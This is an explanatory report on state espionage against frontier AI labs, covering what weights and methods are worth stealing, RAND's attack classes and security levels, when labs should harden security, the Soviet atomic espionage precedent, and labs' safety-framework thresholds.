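# State Espionage Against AI Labs Before AI Models Become Dangerous

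## What states could steal from an AI lab, and how labs decide when to improve security

State espionage against AI labs is the attempt by governments, mainly through their intelligence services, to steal models, methods and designs from companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Only a few companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available at the time. A government might want such a model to strengthen its own AI industry, to write software for its armed forces, or to keep a rival from pulling ahead. A model could serve all these purposes even if it can't yet help anyone cause mass harm.

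AI companies usually reserve their strongest security measures for models that could help cause severe harm. Their safety frameworks define the levels of ability at which a model could do so, called dangerous-capability thresholds, and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. An intelligence service may therefore want a model before its developer thinks it worth protecting from intelligence services. How much this matters depends first on what there is to steal and what a thief could do with it.

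### What a lab holds

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's limits and train away its built-in safeguards. The American research organisation RAND focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) on weights because they are the product of all the data, algorithmic work and computing power that went into a model. RAND cited estimates that the computing power cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival state that stole weights could erase a technological lead that may be years long, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

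To use stolen weights, a thief also needs the model's architecture (its structure before training) and computing power to run it. An attacker might work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of computing at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) in 2024, but a state that wanted to give thousands of programmers or analysts access to a stolen model would need a large stock of chips. Still, nothing else in a lab is so nearly ready for use. The defender's main advantage is that frontier weights fill terabytes, which gives a security team a fair chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them out of the lab.

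The models most worth stealing may be unreleased ones. Developers use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them (Acharya and Delaney, *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*). Some internal copies also lack safeguards because staff need them that way for safety research (Bearman 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*), so a thief who took one would have none to remove.

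Algorithmic insights are the methods and design knowledge that developers use to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers everything from new architectures and ways of cleaning data to techniques for running a finished model more cheaply. The study gives a rough measure of their value. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If the trend holds, developers whose methods are a year behind need about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as much computing power for the same result, and stolen methods could close that gap. To a government short of advanced chips, those methods may be worth more than any single model.

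Stolen insights take more work to use, though. A training recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. An adversary who had stolen the technique before its publication would have gained no model to run. But it could have improved every language model it trained from then on, whereas a stolen weights file starts going out of date as soon as it is taken.

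Insights are also much harder to guard. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and its researchers' memories. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 study thought an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The two kinds of theft overlap, because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

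Training data is less valuable to steal. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a state can often get similar material without breaking in. To use the data, the state also needs everything else that goes into training. The lab's methods for selecting and cleaning the data are worth more, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count those as insights.

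Some labs and their parent companies also design chips and data centres. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) mentioned a Google engineer who had left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Such designs help only an organisation that can get the chips made or the data centres built and powered, which in practice means a state or a very large firm. They would ease the shortage of computing power that limits what such a state can do with stolen weights or methods. A state can also use distillation, training one model on another's outputs, to copy part of a model's ability without taking any of these assets.

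### RAND's classes of attack and levels of protection

RAND's 2024 report gave the field a common scale. It sorts attack operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop operations of that class. Each class includes the abilities of the lower classes. The sums of money and numbers of people below are approximate upper bounds.

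| Class | People and time | Budget | Other means | Typical operations | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hacking, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Opportunistic professional attacks | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major existing infrastructure; or an insider with access but far fewer resources | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
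| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Standard operations of leading cyber powers | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

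To decide what each security level should include, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. It listed 38 ways to obtain the weights, from exploiting flaws in outdated software to bribery and military takeover, and used the experts' judgements to score how feasible each was for each class of operation. RAND then placed each defence in the lowest level whose matching class could carry out the attack it protects against. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals has little reason to defend against them.

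Each level adds much stricter requirements to those of the level below. At SL2, the company stores weights only on servers, never on laptops. At SL3, it starts to treat its own employees as a possible threat and restricts them to software interfaces that make copying difficult. At SL4, it stops trusting ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and runs four independent layers of security, up from two at SL3. At SL5, it runs eight layers and keeps the weights, except for copies in production use, on a network with no outside connection.

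RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It thought off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and a company that sells access to a model has to keep that model online. Specialised hardware for serving a model under SL5 conditions did not exist, and RAND expected that companies would need help from the national security community. RAND also defined SL5 more tentatively than SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

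RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level, so they agreed least about the levels that matter most against states. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five classes to algorithmic insights, with a separate set of levels. A company can aim for different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Protecting insights at the top level would mean banning remote work on the protected methods, restricting researchers' travel and housing them on site.

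### Where the labs stand

No developer publishes a verified security level, so the available figures are informed guesses. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. He thought a few advanced labs might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some labs were well below these levels. In May 2026, Bearman wrote in a newsletter of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that the labs' security was "broadly equivalent" to SL3, with some measures closer to SL4. Anthropic, for example, allowed only approved programs to run on its systems and limited how much data could flow out, although it enforced that limit in the network, and SL4 requires enforcing it in hardware.

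If both estimates are about right, the typical lab moved up by less than one level in a year. The later estimate may be generous. In the same article, Bearman describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which access given to a contractor let unauthorised users reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. By his account they did not reach the model's weights, but SL3 is supposed to include control over who has access. The estimates are also averages, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that security varies across the industry.

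A lab at SL3 has built its defences against criminals and insiders. A standard operation by a leading intelligence service falls in OC4, one class above what those defences can be expected to stop.

### What an attacker can do, and whom it attacks

RAND defines its classes of operation by the resources that go into a particular attack, and names groups of attackers only as examples. The same intelligence service can send a cheap phishing email to one company, put a hundred people on another for a year, and spend several years and a billion dollars on a third. A state's ability to carry out OC5 operations is therefore weak evidence that a particular lab will face one.

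According to RAND, the most cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that such a nation prioritizes most. As an order-of-magnitude check, RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, though the figure isn't broken down by class. At the budget ceilings in the table, a hundred OC4 operations cost as much as one OC5 operation.

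Intelligence services have to ration software flaws that nobody else knows about, as well as money, because each time they use one they risk revealing it to defenders and losing it for other operations. But once a service has built its tools and infrastructure, the next attack costs far less than the first, so it can afford OC4 operations even against fairly low-priority targets.

Nearly every large technology company interests some intelligence service, so a lab needs to know how high it ranks on a service's list of targets, which also includes foreign ministries, weapons programmes and telephone networks. A lab in roughly the top hundred could face an OC4 operation, which calls for SL4, but only one in the top few would face an OC5 operation. A lab can stay well inside the top hundred for years without ever reaching the top few.

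A higher place probably also means more attempts. RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that an OC4 operation against a lab has a one in ten chance of success. Ten independent attempts, by one state or several, would then have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10).

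A government that wants a model may not try to steal it, either because the operation looks too costly or because it expects to buy or build something similar soon. If it does try, it may fail. According to Bengio and colleagues, there was no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is some evidence that no theft has succeeded, but much weaker evidence that no one has tried. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

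### Two dates and a lead time

A state's interest date is the date from which it is willing to spend a given level of effort on stealing from a lab. A state therefore has separate OC4 and OC5 interest dates for the same lab, and the OC5 date will usually be later, if it comes at all. The date can also differ between assets, since a state may want a lab's methods before it wants any particular model.

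The danger date is the date a lab first has a model whose theft could lead to catastrophic harm. Developers set dangerous-capability thresholds in advance to identify that date, but a threshold can fail to identify it correctly. Bearman points out that some internal models may never go through the tests that would show they had crossed a threshold.

The lead time is the time between deciding on a security measure and having it work. It may be days for a software update, but it is long for the upper security levels. RAND warned in 2024 that some SL5 efforts may take years. Top-level protection of insights requires isolated, shielded buildings, which need specialised construction and official accreditation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say these may also take years. Thiergart's task force set out in 2025 to give US labs the option of SL5 within three years, and the *SL5 Standard for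 AI Security* (2026) sets a target of 2028 or 2029.

The exposure period is the time during which attackers of a given class are trying to steal from the lab and the defences against them are not yet in place. It depends on the interest date for that class (*I*), the date the lab decides to build those defences (*D*) and the lead time (*L*). If attackers start as soon as they are willing, the exposure period runs from *I* to *D + L*, so it lasts *D + L − I*, or zero if the defences are ready by *I*.

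Now let *X* be the danger date, and suppose that the interest date, *I*, comes earlier. A lab that wants its defences ready on the danger date has to decide at *X − L*. Even if it does this perfectly, attackers of that class can target its weaker defences from *I* to *X*. A lab that wants its defences ready on the interest date has to decide at *I − L*. It avoids this exposure, but from *I* to *X* it bears the cost and inconvenience of high security for models that could not yet have contributed to a catastrophe. If *I* comes after *X*, the conflict disappears, because a lab that is ready by *X* is also ready for the attackers.

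The lab can test its own models for signs that *X* is near. It has no comparable way to observe *I*, which depends on a foreign government's secret decisions. The lab has to decide which of the two dates should determine when it starts hardening its security.

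## The case for setting security dates by when states become interested

Some people who write about AI security think that by the time a foreign intelligence service is willing to mount a serious operation against a lab, the lab should have defences that can stop it, even if none of its models could yet help cause a catastrophe. On this view, the lab should decide to build those defences at *I − L* and not wait until *X − L*.

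Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closest to stating this as a rule. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that security at American labs only needs to stay ahead of Chinese espionage as it intensifies. He wanted labs to improve their security immediately to resist ordinary economic espionage, which he thought private companies could probably do. Over the next couple of years, as foreign intelligence services stepped up their efforts, he wanted them to adopt much harsher measures with government help.

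The reasoning behind such a rule has five steps:

1. States steal technology that is valuable to them.
2. Frontier models and the methods behind them become valuable to industry, intelligence services and armed forces before any model could help cause a catastrophe.
3. States will therefore try to steal from labs before the danger date.
4. Defences against a capable state take years to build.
5. A lab that waits for the danger date will therefore face those attempts without adequate defences, and some of the attempts will probably succeed.

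Most writers have given only some of these steps. They have often mixed them with a different argument, that states will spy on AI labs because they foresee how powerful later models will be.

### Why value would attract thieves early

States steal technology even when it poses no risk of catastrophe. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), Ladish and Heim cite Chinese hackers who targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs. At the time of writing, Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team and Heim worked on AI governance, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

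The language models of 2022 were far too weak to help cause mass harm, but Ladish and Heim already saw how a government might use them. China had used automated propaganda against Taiwan's elections in 2018, so it might want OpenAI's GPT-3 to write more of it. Models that write code, such as Codex and AlphaCode, might serve as hacking tools. They also saw a purely economic motive. Investors had put $216.6 billion into AI companies, and industrial espionage is especially attractive where victims can't easily detect the theft or enforce their rights.

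Stealing an AI lab's work can save a rival money and time even if the stolen model isn't dangerous. *After Mythos* (Rosen and Covino, 2026), a memo on American policy, warned that access to weights, methods and training data could let adversaries replicate American capabilities and shorten their own research.

But the abilities that an intelligence service wants most may be the same ones that make a model dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos Preview model was too good at cyber operations for public release. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* observed that the incentives to steal the company's weights "just went up significantly". Spy agencies want a model that finds unknown flaws in software because it could do so much damage, so this ability makes a model most valuable to them at about the same time as it makes the model dangerous.

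The claim that models interest states before they become dangerous is more likely to hold for moderate espionage efforts than for extreme ones. A model that speeds up programming or sorts intercepted messages might justify an OC4 operation, since leading cyber powers can mount many of those. A state seems less likely to use one of its few OC5 operations on such a model. A lab could therefore face OC4 attackers years before its models become dangerous, and OC5 attackers only around that time. That would justify starting work on SL4 early, but it wouldn't show that SL5 is needed early too.

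A state also acts on what it believes a model is worth. Ladish and Heim point out that governments may see strategic benefits that don't exist, or miss ones that do. The interest date can therefore fall before a model is of any real use, or long after, so a lab can't reliably estimate it from its models' usefulness alone.

Even a lab that agrees about the timing may hesitate, because strict security slows research and its competitors may not accept the same burden. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. A 10 per cent slowdown may hurt a lab commercially, but he argues that the country is better off if every lab accepts the delay than if a rival steals everything. He also thinks tightening security early slows research less in the long run. If labs do nothing, he expects the US government to impose extreme measures on them all at once, when a delay would hurt most. Ladish and Heim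 argued that security is hard to add to a system after it is built.

### Who has made the argument

Concern about protecting AI labs grew out of worry about catastrophe. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), Zabel and Muehlhauser, who both worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, recommended information security to people who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks (GCR). Ladish and Heim's 2022 follow-up post kept the emphasis on catastrophe but added reasons that states might target labs before AI models become dangerous.

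Ladish and Heim gave three reasons states might become interested in AI labs: near-term military uses, valuable intellectual property, and the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, would have great strategic value. They found the third most worrying because intelligence agencies could read the same arguments that had persuaded people concerned about AI risk. They conceded that a government might ignore AGI labs if it thought AGI too distant to matter, but argued that the labs would produce useful applications along the way, some of them in areas states care about.

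The labs' statements combine the two motives in different proportions. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) based its case on what future models might do to "economic and national security affairs", but it asked for protection far above the norm for commercial technology in the near term. It recommended, for example, that no employee have standing access to critical systems, and that anyone who needed access ask a colleague for temporary access.

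Later that year Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told a reporter that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the file containing the weights of Claude, the company's model. He said the company cared much more about keeping powerful technology out of the wrong hands than about its intellectual property, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* (2023). Anthropic hired people for this work before it had a dangerous model, though a company that expected danger in a few years would also have needed to hire early. Its security team grew from two part-time staff to a few dozen people by early 2024, according to Ladish's *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024).

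OpenAI argued more directly from AI's value. Its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called AI "the most strategic and sought after technology of our time" and said that capable attackers with strategic aims were already pursuing it. Like RAND, it based the case for protecting weights on what had gone into making them. Its threat model did not mention mass harm. A year later, OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) linked the threat to AI's expected power instead, predicting that attackers would become "more tenacious, numerous and persistent" as AGI approached. These statements are better evidence of how OpenAI saw its attackers than of what foreign governments wanted, and a company has something to gain from describing its product as strategic.

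Either view of the deadline can lead to a call to start work now. RAND's 2024 report urged investment "starting today" because models might rapidly become important to national security while defences took years to build. Sella Nevo, one of its lead authors, told VentureBeat that he was worried about future models rather than current ones, and that labs were not on track to stop the attackers who would want them "in a few years". Someone who thinks only the danger date matters could agree with all of this if *X − L* has already arrived.

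Aschenbrenner's essay applies both kinds of reasoning, but to different assets. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them would not help China much, and that labs had to start on weight security now only because it would take years to be ready for AGI. He thought labs were already late in protecting their methods. They were making the breakthroughs on which AGI would depend, so those secrets needed AGI-level protection "years before" the weights did. He estimated that good methods could be worth as much to a rival as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. By his rough figures, American export controls made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese labs, while American labs were leaking methods worth a threefold increase in computing power.

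The argument for protecting methods early depends on a forecast about AGI. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If AGI arrives later, the case for urgency is weaker, but a state that wants cheaper training runs for its own companies today would still have a reason to steal the methods.

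Policy writers have since treated state interest as a present fact, but they haven't always concluded that it should determine when security is in place. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argued that Chinese intelligence services were very likely already targeting American labs, and that secure data centres take years to build while models advance in months. These claims make most of the case for setting security dates by state interest, but he proposed setting the level of protection by each model's risk. Low-risk models would remain unregulated, and only high-risk ones would get military-grade security, with thresholds based on abilities such as strategic planning. The proposal would therefore add no protection for a low-risk model that a state wanted for its commercial value.

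The agenda *AI Security Priorities* argues that as advanced AI systems become more valuable targets, theft of industry secrets becomes more likely. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 policy paper, also called weights and training infrastructure "valuable targets" for well-resourced states. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority. Several of the agenda's authors work for a company that sells security services to labs, although the ranking came from the experts. A successful deterrence strategy would change the schedule, because a state that feared retaliation would become interested later.

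### Soviet atomic espionage

Advocates of early security often compare AI with the atomic bomb. The Soviet theft of atomic secrets is a useful test because the dates of both the bomb's development and the spying are known.

Britain set up the MAUD Committee in spring 1940 to study whether a nuclear weapon was possible. The committee's draft report reached American officials in July 1941 and concluded that a sufficiently pure mass of uranium-235 could sustain the necessary reaction, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that many reports on British and American atomic research reached Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, that same year. Cook names John Cairncross, one of the Cambridge spies, as a source of material.

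More detailed secrets followed. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British project, had passed on calculations for a uranium bomb by 21 January 1944, according to a Soviet military intelligence report of that date quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*. The Soviet Union had a source inside the American project by the end of 1944. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, approached a Soviet representative in New York that year and offered to spy, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Soviet cables of April and May 1945 reported information from Fuchs and Hall on separating uranium.

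The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Soviet intelligence was already receiving reports on the work about four years before any country had a bomb, and about eight years before the Soviet Union did. If the American project had timed its defences for the first test, it would have been open to spies throughout those first four years.

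*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that spies stole about 10,000 pages of technical material, supplied by fewer than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees. Two spies separately delivered the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first test. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union two to three years. Michael Gordin, another historian, considers it an open question whether the espionage saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to check everything laboriously, but he accepts that it removed a great deal of uncertainty.

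However, this case does not show that commercial value attracts spies. An atomic bomb had no commercial market, and the people who pressed for Soviet work on uranium had a weapon in mind. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged the government that February to organise military research on atomic energy. The Soviets stole early because they foresaw a weapon. A critic can accept every date above and still doubt that a state would make the same effort to steal a model that writes good software.

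Soviet foresight was less consistent than this objection suggests. Leading Soviet scientists doubted that anyone could build a uranium weapon under the conditions of the time. The Soviet National Committee of Defence received their assessments in 1941 and decided against a military programme, according to an editorial note in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Conclusion on Proposal of Maslov and Spinel* (1941). Beria suspected that reports from abroad were a ploy to make the Soviet Union waste money on a dead end. Even so, Soviet intelligence was collecting atomic secrets in 1941.

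The Soviet Union could do this because it already had people whose job was to collect foreign technology. Its secret police had a section for scientific and technical intelligence by 1939. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, Harry Gold, the courier who collected material from Fuchs, received a 30-year sentence for sending the Soviets stolen information about American industries. Such a service can collect promising research with little effort, before its government has decided how to use it.

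The heavier effort came once senior officials were paying close attention. On 2 October 1944, nine months before the American test, the head of state security, Boris Merkulov, reported to Lavrenty Beria on the gathering of more detailed intelligence about uranium work abroad (Merkulov, *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, 1944). He marked the letter urgent and was answering an instruction Beria had given three days before. In the terms used for AI labs, the interest date for a modest effort came before the interest date for a major one, and both came before the danger date.

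Aschenbrenner cites a different part of the same history, in which early secrecy worked. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. The next year a German physicist measured graphite wrongly and rejected it. With no published figures to correct the error, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake. Withholding that one result may have mattered more than guarding the bomb factories, and Szilard had to persuade Fermi almost five years before the first bomb test.

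The Soviet case is weaker evidence that early security keeps spies out. The Manhattan Project had an extensive counterintelligence effort, with agents who posed as electricians and gamblers and one who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years. Soviet agents penetrated it anyway, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Part of the trouble was that the project's security staff, as its director General Leslie Groves later told Congress, had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal employees. The army and the FBI, which shared responsibility for catching spies, were also hostile to each other.

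Other differences limit the comparison. Most of the atomic spies acted from ideological conviction, and the Soviet Union could recruit among educated people around the world who shared its ideology. No government today has a similar following among AI researchers. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests, however, that nationalism could play a similar part, and that money may matter more in private companies, where spies expect lighter penalties. The atomic case is also famous because the thefts succeeded and were later discovered. A fair sample would include technologies that no foreign intelligence service tried to steal until they were finished.

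### Why either motive leads to early attacks

Whichever explanation of Soviet motives is right, spies could target a lab before its models are dangerous. If usefulness attracts spies, they will come when a model is worth more to their government than the operation costs, which can happen well before the model is dangerous. If expected power attracts them, they will come when their government starts to believe in that power. That belief may be wrong, but when it is right, it will usually precede the dangerous model. In 1941 Moscow depended on secret reports to learn how seriously the British took the bomb, whereas a government today can read on OpenAI's website that the company is trying to build AGI.

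Attackers also need lead time, up to a year for an OC4 operation and several years for an OC5 one. A state that cared only about the first dangerous model would still have to recruit an insider or gain a foothold in the lab's network well before that model existed. If it wanted to build its own version, it would need the methods even sooner, so that its engineers had time to learn them.

A state's motive for spying affects what a lab should protect first. A government that wants useful products will go after finished models and the code that runs them. One preparing for AGI has more reason to target methods, researchers and lasting access. A lab that guards its weights closely but discusses its methods freely is well prepared only for the first kind of government.

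A lab may also get less warning if states' interest depends on what officials believe about AI rather than on how useful its models are. Models become more useful as they improve, and the lab can track this in its own tests and sales. Officials' beliefs can change much faster. Aschenbrenner expected rival governments to "wake up to AGI" within a few years and make AI the top priority of every intelligence agency. If that happened, a lab could go from facing OC4 operations to facing OC5 operations in far less time than it needs to build SL5 defences.

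Ladish and Heim acknowledge that a government may leave the labs alone if it sees no present or future use for frontier models. But labs make such indifference less likely when they publicise what their next models will be able to do. Each announcement gives foreign governments a reason to want the model, and may bring forward the date when they become interested in that lab.

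## The case for setting security dates by when models become dangerous

The opposing view is that a lab needs its defences against states by the danger date, *X*, and can wait until *X − L* to start building them. Before then, it should protect its models about as carefully as other companies protect valuable trade secrets. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all follow some version of this rule, and none has adopted a rule based on when states become interested.

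### Why the possible harm should decide

The case starts from who bears the loss when a model is stolen. If a foreign service steals a model that writes good software, much of the loss falls on the company that built it, so the company has a reason to prevent the theft and can decide how much prevention is worth. If the stolen model could help someone start a pandemic, most of the loss falls on the public, and the company's own interest is no longer a good guide to how much it should spend on security. People who worry about competition with China dispute the claim about early thefts, because they think those thefts harm the whole country.

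A lab should adopt a security measure if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost. Let *p* be the chance of theft without the measure, *q* the chance with it, *H* the harm a theft would do and *C* the cost of the measure, including slower research. The measure is worthwhile if (*p − q*) × *H* > *C*. For example, a measure that costs $500 million and lowers the chance of theft from 30 to 10 per cent is worthwhile only if a theft would do more than $2.5 billion of harm. The theft of a model that saves a rival some training costs might not do that much harm, but the theft of one that could help kill millions of people would do many times more.

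State interest raises *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds. Supporters of a danger-based rule can accept that and still think *H*, the harm from a theft, should set the date. If attackers already have a 10 per cent chance of success, more interest can raise that chance at most tenfold, while the harm can grow by a factor of thousands.

The labs describe their policies in similar terms. Anthropic wants risk governance to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind addresses risks "in proportion to their severity".

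Proportionality can also justify removing a protection. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped promising to protect its less capable models against distillation, reasoning that they had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. Someone who based security on states' interest in a model would have objected, because a government can want a cheap copy of a useful model even if the model is harmless.

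The other main argument for a danger-based rule is that outsiders can help check it. A lab can publish its thresholds, and an independent evaluator can test whether a model has crossed them. If the date depended on state interest instead, a lab that wanted to delay expensive security could always report that it had seen no sign of such interest. The law now gives published thresholds some force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

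In practice, outsiders can check much less than this suggests. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Companies often defined thresholds with words such as "severe" without giving measurable conditions, and they used phrases such as "as appropriate" to preserve their discretion.

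The thresholds also change. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July 2026, and admitted that it was hard to turn into a test. Since the July change, a model does not cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. This definition may be sensible, but to apply it, an outsider now has to estimate how fast the field is progressing and why. Anthropic has promised a full outside review of its risk reports only if a model crosses this threshold and the company omits important information from the published version, or if the trust that oversees the company asks for one.

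### What the labs' thresholds call for

The table below compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, but it still used the existing thresholds when it released its Astra model the next month.

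Anthropic's policy has separate columns for what the company plans to do and what it recommends to the whole industry. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are the ones it already has in place. Google's Security Level 2+ is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

| Developer | Threshold | Security called for | Are state attackers in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
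| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Company: ASL-3. Industry: precautions against opportunistic theft | No |
| Anthropic | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Company: at least ASL-3. Industry: roughly SL4 | Not in the company's plan; in the recommendation, if they are the strongest plausible attackers |
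| Anthropic | Fully automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Company: research into unprecedented security. Industry: roughly SL4 | Yes, including top-tier states, but only as a recommendation |
| Google | Helps with severe chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Level 2+ | No |
| Google | Helps with severe cyberattacks | Level 2+ | Google mentions them but does not ask for security to stop them |
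| Google | Manipulates people in ways that could do severe harm | Level 2+ | No |
| Google | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 | No |
| Google | Fully automates the work of any of Google's AI research teams | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | Yes, for standard state operations |
| OpenAI | High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release | Not specified |
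| OpenAI | Critical capability in the same areas | Safeguards during development as well | Not specified |

For weapons risks, the labs ask who would gain most from a stolen model and whether those people could steal it. Google expects groups with low to medium resources to gain most from help with biological weapons. It thinks these groups are unlikely to carry out OC3-level thefts, so it calls for security below SL3. But these groups might not have to steal the model themselves. A state could steal it for some other purpose and then leak it, lose it or pass it on.

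Anthropic used a similar argument in May 2025 to narrow its ASL-3 security standard. The standard already excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Version 2.2 of the policy also excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that a biological catastrophe was likely only if many people had access to an unguarded model, and that a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards was more likely than theft to give them that access. It also argued that employees did not change the risk much because relatively few of them could steal a model. Critics replied that an attacker who hacks an employee's account gains that employee's access, so a lab that is vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders.

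In explaining its cyber threshold, Google wrote that models that greatly help cyberattackers "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but it still asked only for Level 2+. It expected that defenders could use AI to automate their own work and that society could adapt after a theft, so it judged that stronger security would slow innovation too much to be worthwhile. In the calculation above, Google accepted that *p* might be high but thought *H* was limited.

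A capability-based rule therefore already includes attacker interest as a factor, though it didn't decide the outcome in this case. Google's argument is also weaker for spies than for criminals. An intelligence service that stole a hacking model would try to keep the theft secret, and defenders who didn't know about the theft would have less reason to hurry.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Under its recommendation for automated AI research, developers should prepare for the strongest plausible attackers who have not joined a credible safety agreement. Countries and companies inside such an agreement would not have to prepare for theft by one another.

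### From commitments to recommendations

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. A future standard, ASL-4, was meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights.

Anthropic dropped this approach in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the company removed its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required measures in place in time. SL4 became a recommendation for the industry, but Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

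Anthropic still makes some promises, but they depend on its competitors. If it has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay work until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them or delay until it can. Neither promise applies if another lab is close behind and lacks strong safety measures, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy.

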